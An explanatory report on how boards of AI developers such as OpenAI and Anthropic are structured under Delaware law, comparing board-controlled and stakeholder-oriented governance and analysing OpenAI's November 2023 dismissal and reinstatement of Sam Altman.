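# Board structures and the safety missions of AI developers: control by the board versus stakeholder-oriented governance

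## What a board can do, whom it serves, and the two models

A board of directors is the small group of people who hold final authority over a corporation. They appoint the chief executive, approve the largest decisions and, in most companies, answer to the shareholders who elect them. In artificial intelligence (AI), the board's role has become a safety matter. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, both say that safety or benefit to humanity comes before profit, and both set up unusual boards to hold themselves to that commitment. According to *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024), these boards are based on the idea that a developer that looks only to profit will make unsafe choices whenever they bring in more money.

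There are two main board designs. A managerial board is accountable for one purpose, or to one group, and controls the executives on its behalf. A pluralist board must weigh the interests of several groups, has members chosen by several groups, or both. The dispute is over which design keeps a company to its stated mission when investors and staff disagree with the directors. Much of the answer depends on the law of Delaware, where most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated.

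### The powers of a Delaware board

Under section 141 of Delaware's corporation statute, in the subchapter *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who manage it. The company's founding document, called the certificate of incorporation or charter, sets the classes of shares, their votes and the company's stated purpose, and it can shift some of the board's power to others. Directors act as a body. Unless the charter or the bylaws (the company's internal rules) set other numbers, a majority of the directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides. On a board of six, four directors make a quorum, and three of those four can carry a decision. Without a meeting, all six must consent.

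Section 142 covers the officers, including the chief executive. The bylaws or the board determine how officers are chosen and how long they serve, so in practice the board hires and fires the chief executive. Neither section requires the directors to give a reason. OpenAI's directors used this power in November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman, who returned within days.

Directors learn most of what they know about the company from its executives, though, and section 141 protects a director who relies in good faith on the officers' reports. This protection is fair to part-time directors, but it also allows a board to stay within the law while knowing little beyond what the chief executive has told it.

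Directors keep their seats only as long as their electors want them there. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove a director with or without cause. If the directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need cause unless the charter provides otherwise. A charter can also give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the company's directors, depends on this kind of class vote. A person or body with enough votes to elect or remove most of the directors is usually called a controlling holder.

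In an ordinary start-up, the investors tend to hold that position. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), venture capital firms typically buy preferred shares, which come with extra rights. They also insist on board seats and often end up with most of the votes. Through the board, they can influence who runs the company, how it spends its money and whether it is sold. Investors with a majority of the votes who want a different chief executive can therefore elect new directors, who can then vote to replace the executive.

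### Whom the directors serve

Directors have fiduciary duties to act with care and loyalty for the corporation and for those it exists to serve. Whom it serves depends on its legal form.

The board of an ordinary for-profit corporation serves the shareholders, and Delaware judges have said so bluntly. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a dispute over the classified-advertising site craigslist, Chancellor William Chandler refused to accept a policy that openly aimed at something other than the company's economic value to its stockholders. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, later wrote that directors may consider other groups "only as a means of promoting stockholder welfare". Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) quote both men in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* and take the law to be fairly settled.

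Some scholars read directors' duties more loosely. David Millon, in the UCLA Law Review's *Micro-Symposium on Competing Theories of Corporate Governance* (2014), holds that directors need not maximise shareholders' wealth, as long as they do not disregard shareholders for the sake of others. In the same collection, Christopher Bruner notes that courts describe the duty as owed "to the corporation and its stockholders", and thinks people read into that phrase whatever purpose they already favour.

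Courts seldom settle this dispute because, under the business judgment rule, they do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. A careful director can nearly always describe a cautious decision as good for shareholders in the long run. A director is mainly at risk if she writes down that shareholders will lose from the decision and that she intends them to.

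A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to the charity's stated purpose, and usually only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue to enforce them, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the Harvard Law Review. Some states may also let donors sue, but Delaware does not. Elections do little to hold directors accountable either, since in most nonprofits the sitting directors choose their successors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think the accountability problem may be severe. Nonprofits also cannot sell shares in their profits, which is a serious handicap in a business that needs as much capital as AI does.

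A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter must name at least one specific public benefit, under section 362 of the Delaware Code. An ordinary company's charter can simply state its purpose as any lawful business, under section 102. Section 365 requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. (Everyone a company materially affects, including its investors, is a stakeholder.) The section does not rank or weight these interests.

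Section 365 also makes the duty hard to breach. Directors satisfy it if they inform themselves, have no personal conflict and avoid a decision that no person of sound judgment would approve. Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict. Directors owe no duty to the outside beneficiaries, so a member of the public cannot sue the board for neglecting the public's interests. If a director without a conflict fails to strike the balance, the failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of personal liability, unless the charter provides otherwise.

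Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and section 367 excludes most of them. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they file. For a company on a national stock exchange, the threshold is the lower of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. In a private company worth $500 billion, 2% is about $10 billion of stock, but once that company lists, $2 million is enough. In an ordinary corporation, a textbook on Open Casebook notes, the statute sets no minimum holding for a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf. A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on its progress towards the public benefit. It doesn't have to share that report with anyone else unless its charter or bylaws require it.

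### A delay that costs $1 billion

For example, suppose a developer has a new model ready for sale. The safety staff want three more months of tests, which the finance department expects to cost $1 billion in lost profit. The tests would remove a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the company $20 billion and people outside it $200 billion. On average, then, the delay saves the company $200 million and outsiders $2 billion. After subtracting the lost profit, waiting leaves shareholders $800 million worse off, but everyone taken together $1.2 billion better off.

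If the developer is an ordinary corporation, its directors may still delay, but they need a reason based on shareholders' interests. On these figures, delay costs shareholders more than it saves them. In practice, nobody knows that the probability is 1%, so the directors have room for judgment. At 5%, the company's own expected loss is $1 billion and the delay breaks even for shareholders too. The business judgment rule favors a board that delays because it believes the 5% figure or fears for the company's reputation. But if the board records that its true reason is the $2 billion of harm to strangers, any shareholder could raise the objection from *eBay*.

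If the same board releases the model and the accident happens, the victims may have claims under other law, such as product liability, but none over how the directors weighed the risk. Shareholders could try to show that the directors never set up a proper system to monitor compliance. Directors have a duty to do so, which the Delaware Supreme Court has tied to good faith and Usha Rodrigues discusses in the UCLA collection. But this claim would do little against directors who had such a system and released the model despite the risk.

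By contrast, the directors of a nonprofit whose purpose is safe AI for the public are there to count the $2 billion. The $1 billion matters to them as money for the mission, which is not trivial because the nonprofit has to fund next year's research. They are free to delay the release. Going ahead would be harder to defend, but only the attorney general or a dissenting director could challenge it. Staff, customers and the people at risk would have no standing.

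The directors of a PBC may openly accept the $800 million loss, or they may release the model on schedule. If they inform themselves and have no conflict of interest, a court would probably uphold either decision, so the balancing duty permits caution but does not require it. Only shareholders above the threshold can sue, and on these numbers they gain financially from a release. One of them might still sue over a reckless release, out of conviction or out of fear for the share price after an accident, but it would be unwise to count on that.

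*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that some scholars consider the PBC form nearly redundant, since the business judgment rule already protects ordinary directors who take others' interests into account. This slightly understates the form's value, because it removes the shareholders' best legal argument against a board that is frank about its reasons. That helps a board that has to explain a billion-dollar delay. But the form does not stop majority shareholders who dislike the delay from simply replacing the directors, without suing anyone. The new directors can then release the model.

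### Managerial and pluralist boards

The two models therefore have to differ over elections and dismissals as much as over duties. A managerial board's main power is to appoint, supervise and dismiss the chief executive, and it uses that power for one purpose or one group. This describes both a nonprofit board with a safety mission and the board of an ordinary company with one dominant shareholder, so the model's merit depends on the purpose the board serves.

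This report uses "managerialism" to mean control by the board, but in older writing on companies it means nearly the opposite: the executives run the firm and the directors approve what the executives propose. Bebchuk and Tallarita use the older sense when they warn of a "managerialist agenda". Stewart (2009), in *Bainbridge's The New Corporate Governance (in Context)*, argues that if boards remain rubber stamps, a theory of board control is no more than managerialism in that older sense. The same is true of a managerial board that cannot in fact dismiss its chief executive.

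People often confuse two kinds of pluralism. With plural duties, one group elects the directors, but the directors must weigh many interests, as in a PBC with a single controlling holder. With divided appointment, several groups each fill some of the seats. The best-known example is codetermination in Germany, where employees of large companies elect up to half of the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the executives. A 2018 bill in the United States Congress, the Accountable Capitalism Act, would also have reserved board seats for employees. McDonnell and Rozenshtein mention worker cooperatives and credit unions as related models, and suggest that AI safety organisations or the government might name a director or two at an AI developer. Delaware law allows this because a charter can give a class of shares the right to elect a director, and the company can issue that class to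 whomever it likes.

In practice, a director who owes duties to several groups can neglect the staff without penalty if the staff have no votes, whereas a director elected by the staff can lose the seat for doing so. Even so, a director of a Delaware company owes loyalty to the whole corporation and cannot simply act as the delegate of the group that elected them.

| | Directors answer for one purpose or group | Directors must weigh several interests |
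|---|---|---|
| One body fills most seats | Managerial: a charity whose directors choose their successors | Pluralist by duty: a PBC with one controlling holder |
| Several groups fill seats | Pluralist by appointment: an ordinary company whose investors and staff each elect directors | Pluralist in both ways: a PBC whose investors, staff and an outside body each elect directors |

### The case for a board in command

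The leading argument for strong boards is law professor Stephen Bainbridge's theory of director primacy. His essay for the *Micro-Symposium on Competing Theories of Corporate Governance* starts from the economist Kenneth Arrow's distinction between groups that decide by consensus and groups that hand decisions to a central authority. Consensus works where people have roughly the same information and interests, but shareholders in a large company do not. They disagree about strategy and about how long to wait for a return, and most own too little to justify the time it takes to read the accounts. Sending all the information to one place and letting a few people decide is more efficient.

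Bainbridge then makes a point that matters a good deal for safety boards. If B can review every decision A makes, authority has passed from A to B. Giving shareholders the power to overrule the directors therefore amounts to letting them make the decisions, even if they review only the big ones.

Bainbridge wants the board to have this authority so that it can increase shareholder wealth. *Will the Real Shareholder Primacy Please Stand Up?* (Lipton, 2024) reviews the book in which he defends that aim at length. A founder who cares about safety has to keep the board's authority but give it a different purpose. Most of Bainbridge's argument still applies, because his point about scattered information holds whatever the company is for. But outsiders can judge a profit-seeking board partly by the company's share price, and they have no comparable measure for "the benefit of humanity." The argument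 from information also counts against the board, since the executives know more than the directors do. Rodrigues, who is otherwise sympathetic to the theory, has argued that the modern board, with its large majority of independent outsiders, is poorly suited to the role Bainbridge gives it.

Some evidence suggests that a board can do without shareholders above it. Nonprofit foundations own operating companies in parts of Europe, especially Denmark. According to McDonnell and Rozenshtein, studies generally find that these companies do as well financially as comparable ordinary ones, often with somewhat less risk. Evidence on their social conduct is more limited but points the same way. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adds that, according to this research, it seems to help when the foundation's directors keep some separation from the managers of the business. It is doubtful that any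 of these findings apply to companies that must raise billions from outsiders every year.

### The case for balancing, and the case against

The legal scholars Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout developed the best-known theory of the pluralist board, team production. An engineer may spend years learning one company's systems, and a supplier may build a plant to serve one customer. Such investments are worth little anywhere else, so each party fears that the others will take the gains once it has invested. Their solution is for all the parties, including shareholders, to give up control to a board that belongs to none of them, which Blair and Stout call a "mediating hierarch". The board divides the gains, and people invest because they trust it to divide them fairly.

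Millon admires the theory but thinks boards do not behave as it describes. The law allows directors to mediate but does not require them to, so the outcome depends on which group presses hardest, and shareholders had been winning. In 2014 he pointed out that stocks had returned more than 650% in 25 years while real wages stagnated. He proposed longer terms for directors and changes to executive pay. Ronald Gilson, a law professor at Columbia, raises another difficulty: the faster the business environment changes, the more a company needs to be able to adapt, and the less it gains from protecting long-term investments like the engineer's. This matters for AI developers because few industries change faster than theirs.

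The strongest criticism of duties to multiple groups came after 2019, when the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, promised to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Lipton notes that shareholders came last on the list. Bebchuk and Tallarita looked for effects of this promise and found almost none. Of twenty companies whose chief executives sat on the Roundtable's board, ten amended their governance guidelines in the following year, and nine of those ten did not change the wording on corporate purpose.

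Bebchuk and Tallarita attribute this to incentives, arguing that directors will not protect other groups at shareholders' expense even when they are allowed to. Only shareholders elect the directors. At the same twenty companies, shares made up 56% of the average outside director's pay, and 91% of the average chief executive's pay depended on performance, mostly financial. Only three of the companies tied the chief executive's bonus to any measured benefit for another group, and at one of them, Marriott, the weights were 1% for employee satisfaction and 2% for guest satisfaction.

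Many American states have statutes that let directors consider employees, customers and communities when they sell a company. With Kobi Kastiel, the two also examined sales of sizeable public companies to private equity firms under such statutes from 2000 to 2019. Directors and executives bargained for a good price for shareholders and often for payments and jobs for themselves, but in almost all cases they asked for no limit on the buyer's freedom to lay people off. Company sales are unusual, and an AI developer's decision about a release is different, but the study is evidence of how directors use their discretion when shareholders hold the votes.

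Bebchuk and Tallarita also object to divided appointment. They argue that someone would have to decide how many seats each group gets, and that customers and small suppliers are too scattered, and change too often, to hold a sensible election. Bebchuk and Tallarita would rather protect these groups through law and regulation, and they fear that trusting boards to be benevolent will delay such measures. McDonnell and Rozenshtein have the same fear about AI regulators.

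The day after Bebchuk and Tallarita published a summary of their argument in March 2020, the law firm Wachtell Lipton answered with *Professor Bebchuk's Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance* (2020), a memorandum that restated its call to abandon shareholder primacy. The Oxford economist Colin Mayer objected that the two were asking which arrangement makes the most money rather than which is best for society. Bebchuk and Tallarita replied that they were asking his question and had reached a different answer. Mayer also suggested that the directors in the takeover study had merely followed the shareholder-first norms of their day. That is a fair point, but the deals from the last few years of the study, when talk of stakeholders was common, looked no better.

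A better reply, at least for AI developers, is that the argument depends on who elects the board. Bebchuk and Tallarita were writing about public companies whose shareholders elect the board. If directors serve the people who can remove them, then directors elected by a body that cares about safety ought to care about it too. Their case against plural duties therefore partly supports OpenAI's and Anthropic's experiments. It leaves open who chooses the members of that body, and what happens when those members lose the courage to act.

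*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a Harvard chapter, adds employees and suppliers as a source of commercial pressure that neither side had considered. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had attributed mission drift, the gradual replacement of a social purpose by commercial aims, to shareholders. Small shareholders in a public company do not feel responsible for the outcome of a takeover, so they sell to the highest bidder, even one who will drop the mission, and boards drop it first to keep their jobs. The remedy in that account is to take power from shareholders. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic did so but remained exposed to pressure from their employees and big technology suppliers, whose large stakes in future profits make them "superstakeholders". Scarce researchers can leave and a cloud provider can hire them, so neither group needs a board vote to apply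 that pressure. This is a problem for divided appointment, because giving a board seat to staff who own shares may strengthen the push for profit.

### Four questions for any mission board

Titles and mission statements reveal little about which model a company has. Four questions reveal more.

1. Who appoints and removes the directors? The answer is in the voting rights of each class of shares and, where a trust or a nonprofit holds the votes, in the rules for choosing its trustees or directors.
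2. Who can dismiss the chief executive? On paper it is nearly always the board. In practice it also depends on whether the company can carry on the week after.
3. What must the directors weigh? The legal form supplies part of the answer and the purpose clause in the charter the rest.
4. Who can change the rules, and who can enforce them? A charter amendment ordinarily takes a proposal from the board and a majority of the shareholders' votes, so a safeguard in the charter is secure only while the holders of those votes want it, unless the charter sets a higher bar or gives someone a veto. Enforcement needs a person with standing to sue and a reason to bother.

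## OpenAI in November 2023: a board dismisses its chief executive and loses

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. The board had the legal power to do this but could not make the dismissal last. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were set to leave the board. This was a managerial board in nearly pure form. It was responsible for one purpose, its members chose their own successors, and neither investors nor staff could vote them out.

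### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its certificate of incorporation committed it to funding AI research that would benefit the public, and the directors owed their duties to that purpose alone. Donations did not cover the cost of the research, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors and grant them to staff.

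The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., kept control through a chain of companies, which TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* traces. The nonprofit wholly owned a management company that controlled the for-profit business. A separate holding company pooled the stakes of the nonprofit, the employees and the investors, and owned most of the operating company, OpenAI Global, LLC. Microsoft had a minority share in the operating company's profits.

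The subsidiary capped each investor's profit at a multiple of the sum invested, agreed in advance, and any profit above the cap went to the nonprofit. Microsoft's multiple was 100, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, so its first $1 billion could return $100 billion before the nonprofit received any of the excess. Since investors valued all of OpenAI at $80 billion in early 2024, the cap can't have done much to reduce anyone's interest in growth.

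OpenAI warned investors and employees about the terms in a large purple notice at the start of their documents, which it showed in its 2019 description of the structure. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes at any one time. Where the mission and the investors' interests might conflict, for instance over payouts, only directors without a stake could vote. On its website, OpenAI advised investors to treat their money as if it were a donation. It also promised that licences for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would benefit the nonprofit and humanity instead of investors. Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, invested more than $13 billion on these terms by 2024.

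### Six directors and four votes

In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and chair of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

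The three outsiders could not have dismissed Altman alone, because three of six is neither a quorum nor a majority. Sutskever gave them the fourth vote. He explained the timing under oath in October 2025, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early funder, brought against the company. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which a user posted on the forum LessWrong, he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but thought it unfeasible until several directors left in quick succession, for unrelated reasons. Their departures left a board on which most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman.

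The board's power over its chief executive depended on which directors had recently resigned. A controlling shareholder can rebuild a majority by electing new directors, but at OpenAI only the directors could fill a seat, and the chief executive was one of them.

In the weeks before the vote, the outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. He used disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear". He also sent a second memo, about Brockman.

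### Friday to Tuesday

The board announced the dismissal on Friday in a short statement on the company's website (OpenAI, 2023). The directors said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work, but they gave no example. The chief technology officer, Mira Murati, became interim chief executive at once. The directors also removed Brockman as chair, but expected him to stay at the company and report to Murati. He resigned the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) noted reports of three more departures, including that of the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

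Microsoft's first response was a mild statement that the change would not affect its partnership with OpenAI and that it remained committed to Murati and her team (O'Brien, 2023).

Over the weekend the directors looked for a way to hold their position. Sutskever recalled a proposal, on Saturday or Sunday, to merge OpenAI with Anthropic and put Anthropic's leaders in charge. He did not know which side had approached the other. He opposed the idea but remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. Anthropic's leaders raised practical obstacles on a call, and the talks ended almost immediately.

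At another meeting after the dismissal, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that it would be consistent. Her answer follows from OpenAI's structure, because directors who owe their duty to a public purpose have no duty to keep the company alive if they believe it works against that purpose. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that these were not among them.

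Murati used her two days as interim chief executive to press for Altman's return, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By Sunday the directors had replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Shear then threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

On Monday, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI division, as Good Morning America later recounted. It also assured OpenAI's employees that there would be jobs for all of them. More than 90% of the staff threatened to quit over the dismissal, according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*. Sutskever changed sides and signed a letter supporting Altman's return. He has since said he regretted his part in the affair, Fortune (2026) reported from the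 trial of Musk's lawsuit.

A lot of money depended on the outcome. OpenAI was preparing a tender offer, in which outside investors would buy shares from employees who otherwise had few chances to sell. After the dismissal, investors began to pull out of such purchases and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital completed the purchase in February 2024 at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, about 2.8 times its $29 billion valuation a year earlier.

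The board agreed on Tuesday 21 November to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. The new members were Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman regained his seat in March 2024. Microsoft obtained a nonvoting seat, which it later gave up.

The directors gave way because they expected that otherwise they would be left in charge of a company without employees. No legally binding vote forced them to reverse the dismissal. With Altman and Brockman off the board, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could still have outvoted Sutskever three to one after he changed his mind.

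### What the directors knew

Toner gave the fullest public account in May 2024, on The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright. The board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, she said, and Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, though he presented himself as a director without a financial interest. She also said that he several times gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that in October 2023, after she co-wrote a paper that criticised OpenAI, he lied to other directors to try to get her off the board.

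According to Toner, the decisive conversations took place that same month. Two executives, whom she did not name, told the board that they could not trust Altman, that he had created a toxic atmosphere, and that they thought he was the wrong person to lead the company to AGI. They sent screenshots to back this up. She said they had since tried to play down what they told the board.

Some of Toner's examples are weaker than others. On the Effective Altruism Forum, commenters on the post *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)* pointed out that OpenAI staff had seen ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, and that developers had been able to use the underlying model since March 2022. If so, an executive might honestly have thought that the launch did not need the board's attention. One commenter sensibly replied that whether the omission was reasonable depends on what else the board was hearing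 about. A chief executive who tells the board about trivial matters but not a product launch is harder to excuse than one who meets the board once a year to review the accounts.

Sutskever also objected to Toner's paper. He thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and testified that he had at one point told Altman he supported her removal. His views do not settle whether Altman lied to other directors about the paper, which was Toner's actual complaint. OpenAI did not answer her examples one by one. When PYMNTS asked for comment, the company pointed to a statement it had already issued.

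In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He stood by the main charge when he testified at the trial in May 2026 (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). But his deposition shows that little checking had been done. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He repeated her report that Altman had lost an earlier job, at the start-up incubator Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. She had heard this from a colleague, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also did not speak to several other people whose experiences he described in the memo. When asked why, he said that it had not occurred to him. He had suggested witnesses in the memo for the board to interview, but he recalled no discussion among the directors about interviewing them.

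When he testified, he still owned a stake in OpenAI that had risen in value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying for his lawyers. His criticism of the board's procedure, which he gave under questioning by OpenAI's own lawyer, suited the company. His criticism of Altman deserves somewhat more weight because it went against that interest.

### The review by WilmerHale

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but did not release the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. The committee existed because of the deal that had restored Altman, which is a reason to treat the investigation with some caution, though Sutskever testified that he knew of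 no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence.

According to the summary, WilmerHale concluded that the old directors' public statement had accurately described their decision and reasons, and that they had acted within their broad discretion. Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith, according to Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). But they had hurried, giving important partners no notice, making no full inquiry and never letting Altman respond. They thought the dismissal would ease the company's management troubles and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

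WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Good Morning America reported this as a finding that the removal was not warranted, which is a much stronger claim. A board needs no grounds to dismiss a chief executive, so many dismissals are neither required nor improper. On the published findings, Altman's was one of them.

The evidence establishes fairly well that four directors had stopped trusting what Altman told them, that at least two senior colleagues had complained to them about his conduct, and that the directors acted on those complaints hastily and without testing them. It remains unclear whether Altman deliberately deceived the board and whether his conduct was bad enough to justify the upheaval. Without the full WilmerHale report, outsiders have to choose between the accounts of people who fell out with each other.

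### How much of this was about safety

Toner has denied the early and widespread assumption that the directors were trying to stop an alarming technical advance (Fortune, 2024). WilmerHale found that the board's decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. In her trial testimony, Toner again said that the dismissal had no single cause and resulted from a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

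This seems to conflict with her complaint about inaccurate accounts of safety processes, but both can be true. The directors dismissed Altman because they could not rely on what he told them about anything, including safety, and not because he wanted to release a dangerous model. A part-time board gets most of its information through the chief executive. If that information is unreliable, the board cannot tell a safe release from an unsafe one, even if every release so far has been safe.

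Sutskever's memo contains one allegation close to a safety decision. The decision was whether GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, had to go through the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. Sutskever accused Altman of misleading Murati about the view of a colleague, Jason Kwon, on this question. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed it. He had believed Murati's account without asking Kwon.

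No launch was waiting for the board's approval in November 2023, and no staff member or investor was openly demanding that the directors accept a risk. The facts therefore support a narrower claim than the common one that a safety board tried to stop a reckless company and lost. The episode is good evidence about whether such a board can remove a chief executive. It is much weaker evidence about whether the same staff would have revolted if the directors had published a test result and asked for three months' delay, which some employees might have supported.

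### Why the legal power failed

A board that dismisses a chief executive needs a replacement who will do the job and a workforce that will follow the replacement. OpenAI's directors had neither for more than a day or two. They appointed two interim chief executives in five days, and one ended up pressing them to reverse the dismissal while the other pressed them to justify it.

A mass resignation is ordinarily hard to organise, because each person who signs risks losing a salary if the others back down. Microsoft's job offer removed that risk for OpenAI's staff. Employees' large stakes in the company gave them a reason to stay only while they expected their colleagues to stay, because shares in an AI developer are worth little once its researchers have gone. Similarly, depositors in a bank run would all prefer the bank to survive, but they withdraw their money because they expect the others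 to do so.

Toner's explanation of the staff's behaviour has less to do with Microsoft. She said employees heard early on that either Altman would return immediately, with a new board of his choosing, or the company would be destroyed. By her account, some were about to make a lot of money from the share sale, while others loved their team or believed in the work. She also said people were afraid to speak against Altman's return because they had seen him retaliate against critics. She has an obvious interest in that last reason, and it is hard to test because a signature doesn't show whether someone signed out of fear or loyalty.

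Microsoft's leverage went beyond jobs. It had supplied much of OpenAI's money, a substantial part of it apparently as credit for cloud computing, and it ran the servers on which OpenAI trained and operated its models. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access. There is no sign that Microsoft threatened to do so in November 2023. But its chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman, as Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) recalled, and every director could see that OpenAI's access might be at risk.

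McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that Microsoft had in effect offered Altman and Brockman a chance to rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft. This bears on Toner's remark about destroying the company. If OpenAI had collapsed, its researchers would have carried on under the same leader at a company whose directors answer to shareholders, and it is hard to see how that would have served the mission. Had they stopped work instead, OpenAI's directors could at least have claimed to have slowed something they distrusted.

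The directors also never publicly gave an example to support their one-sentence reason while it could still have made a difference. They may have had a decent motive, since much of their evidence came from Murati, who was by then running the company, and publishing it would have exposed her. But employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation nobody would explain, and most of them, unsurprisingly, chose the leader.

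### Staff and suppliers as superstakeholders

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* draws a general theory from these events. Hart and Zingales attributed "amoral drift", their name for mission drift, to the shareholders of public companies. OpenAI had no such shareholders, so the chapter attributes the drift there to superstakeholders, meaning the staff and suppliers with large stakes in the company's future profits.

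The reasoning starts from how start-ups pay. A young company has too little cash to pay scarce researchers or a cloud provider what they could charge, and banks are reluctant to lend to it, so it pays partly in equity, meaning a share of future profits. An employee on a plain salary or an unpaid supplier prefers a stable company, because they could lose their job or the money they are owed if it fails, and would get nothing extra if it did very well. Owning equity changes what they want, because they then share in the profits of a big success.

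Suppose an engineer owns 0.01% of a developer. Under a cautious plan, the company will certainly be worth $30 billion. Under a fast plan, it has an even chance of being worth $80 billion or nothing. If she had only her salary, she would choose the cautious plan, because the fast one has a 50% chance of putting her out of work. But her shares are worth $3 million under the cautious plan and an average of $4 million under the fast one. Losing her job would also hardly matter if another laboratory would hire her within a week, and she does not count harm to people outside the company.

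An ordinary small shareholder may want the fast plan as much as the engineer does but can do little except vote or sell, while the engineer and her colleagues can stop the company from functioning. Under this theory, the nonprofit structure looks worse than useless, because a board with no link to investors or staff may not notice how angry they are.

That last part is openly speculative, and Sutskever's testimony counts against it. He had co-founded OpenAI, led its research and worked there every day, yet he testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal. His misjudgment suggests that the board's distance from the office was not the whole problem.

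### A weak board or a bad one

A simpler explanation is that these particular directors handled the dismissal badly. They relied on one main source, failed to interview witnesses, gave Microsoft no warning and appointed a successor who wanted her predecessor back. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. On this account, the episode is weak evidence about nonprofit control, because a dismissal handled this way might have failed at any company.

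The two explanations differ over what would have happened if the directors had interviewed the witnesses, found a successor committed to the job, and then briefed Microsoft and published three solid examples on the Friday. If poor handling caused the board's defeat, the dismissal would probably have held, but if the superstakeholders caused it, staff and Microsoft would probably have reversed the dismissal anyway.

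Microsoft's conduct on the first day favours the simpler explanation. It promised to work with Murati, and it offered Altman a job only after the company had begun to break up. A supplier trying to remove an obstacle to its profits is unlikely to have begun that way. Shear's demand for evidence also supports the simpler explanation, since he had no history with the board and presumably would have stayed if its case had convinced him. No one has shown how many employees signed for the money. The share sale makes that motive plausible, but people who liked their boss and their work would have signed too. Employees with shares do not always want to go faster either, and in 2026 some of them called for a slower pace.

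The directors did have a reason for their bad procedure. Toner and Sutskever both believed that Altman would stop them if he found out, so they told almost nobody. A proper inquiry would have meant questioning his subordinates for weeks, and one of them would very likely have told him. If Toner and Sutskever were right, even better directors would have had to choose between surprising Altman and investigating him properly.

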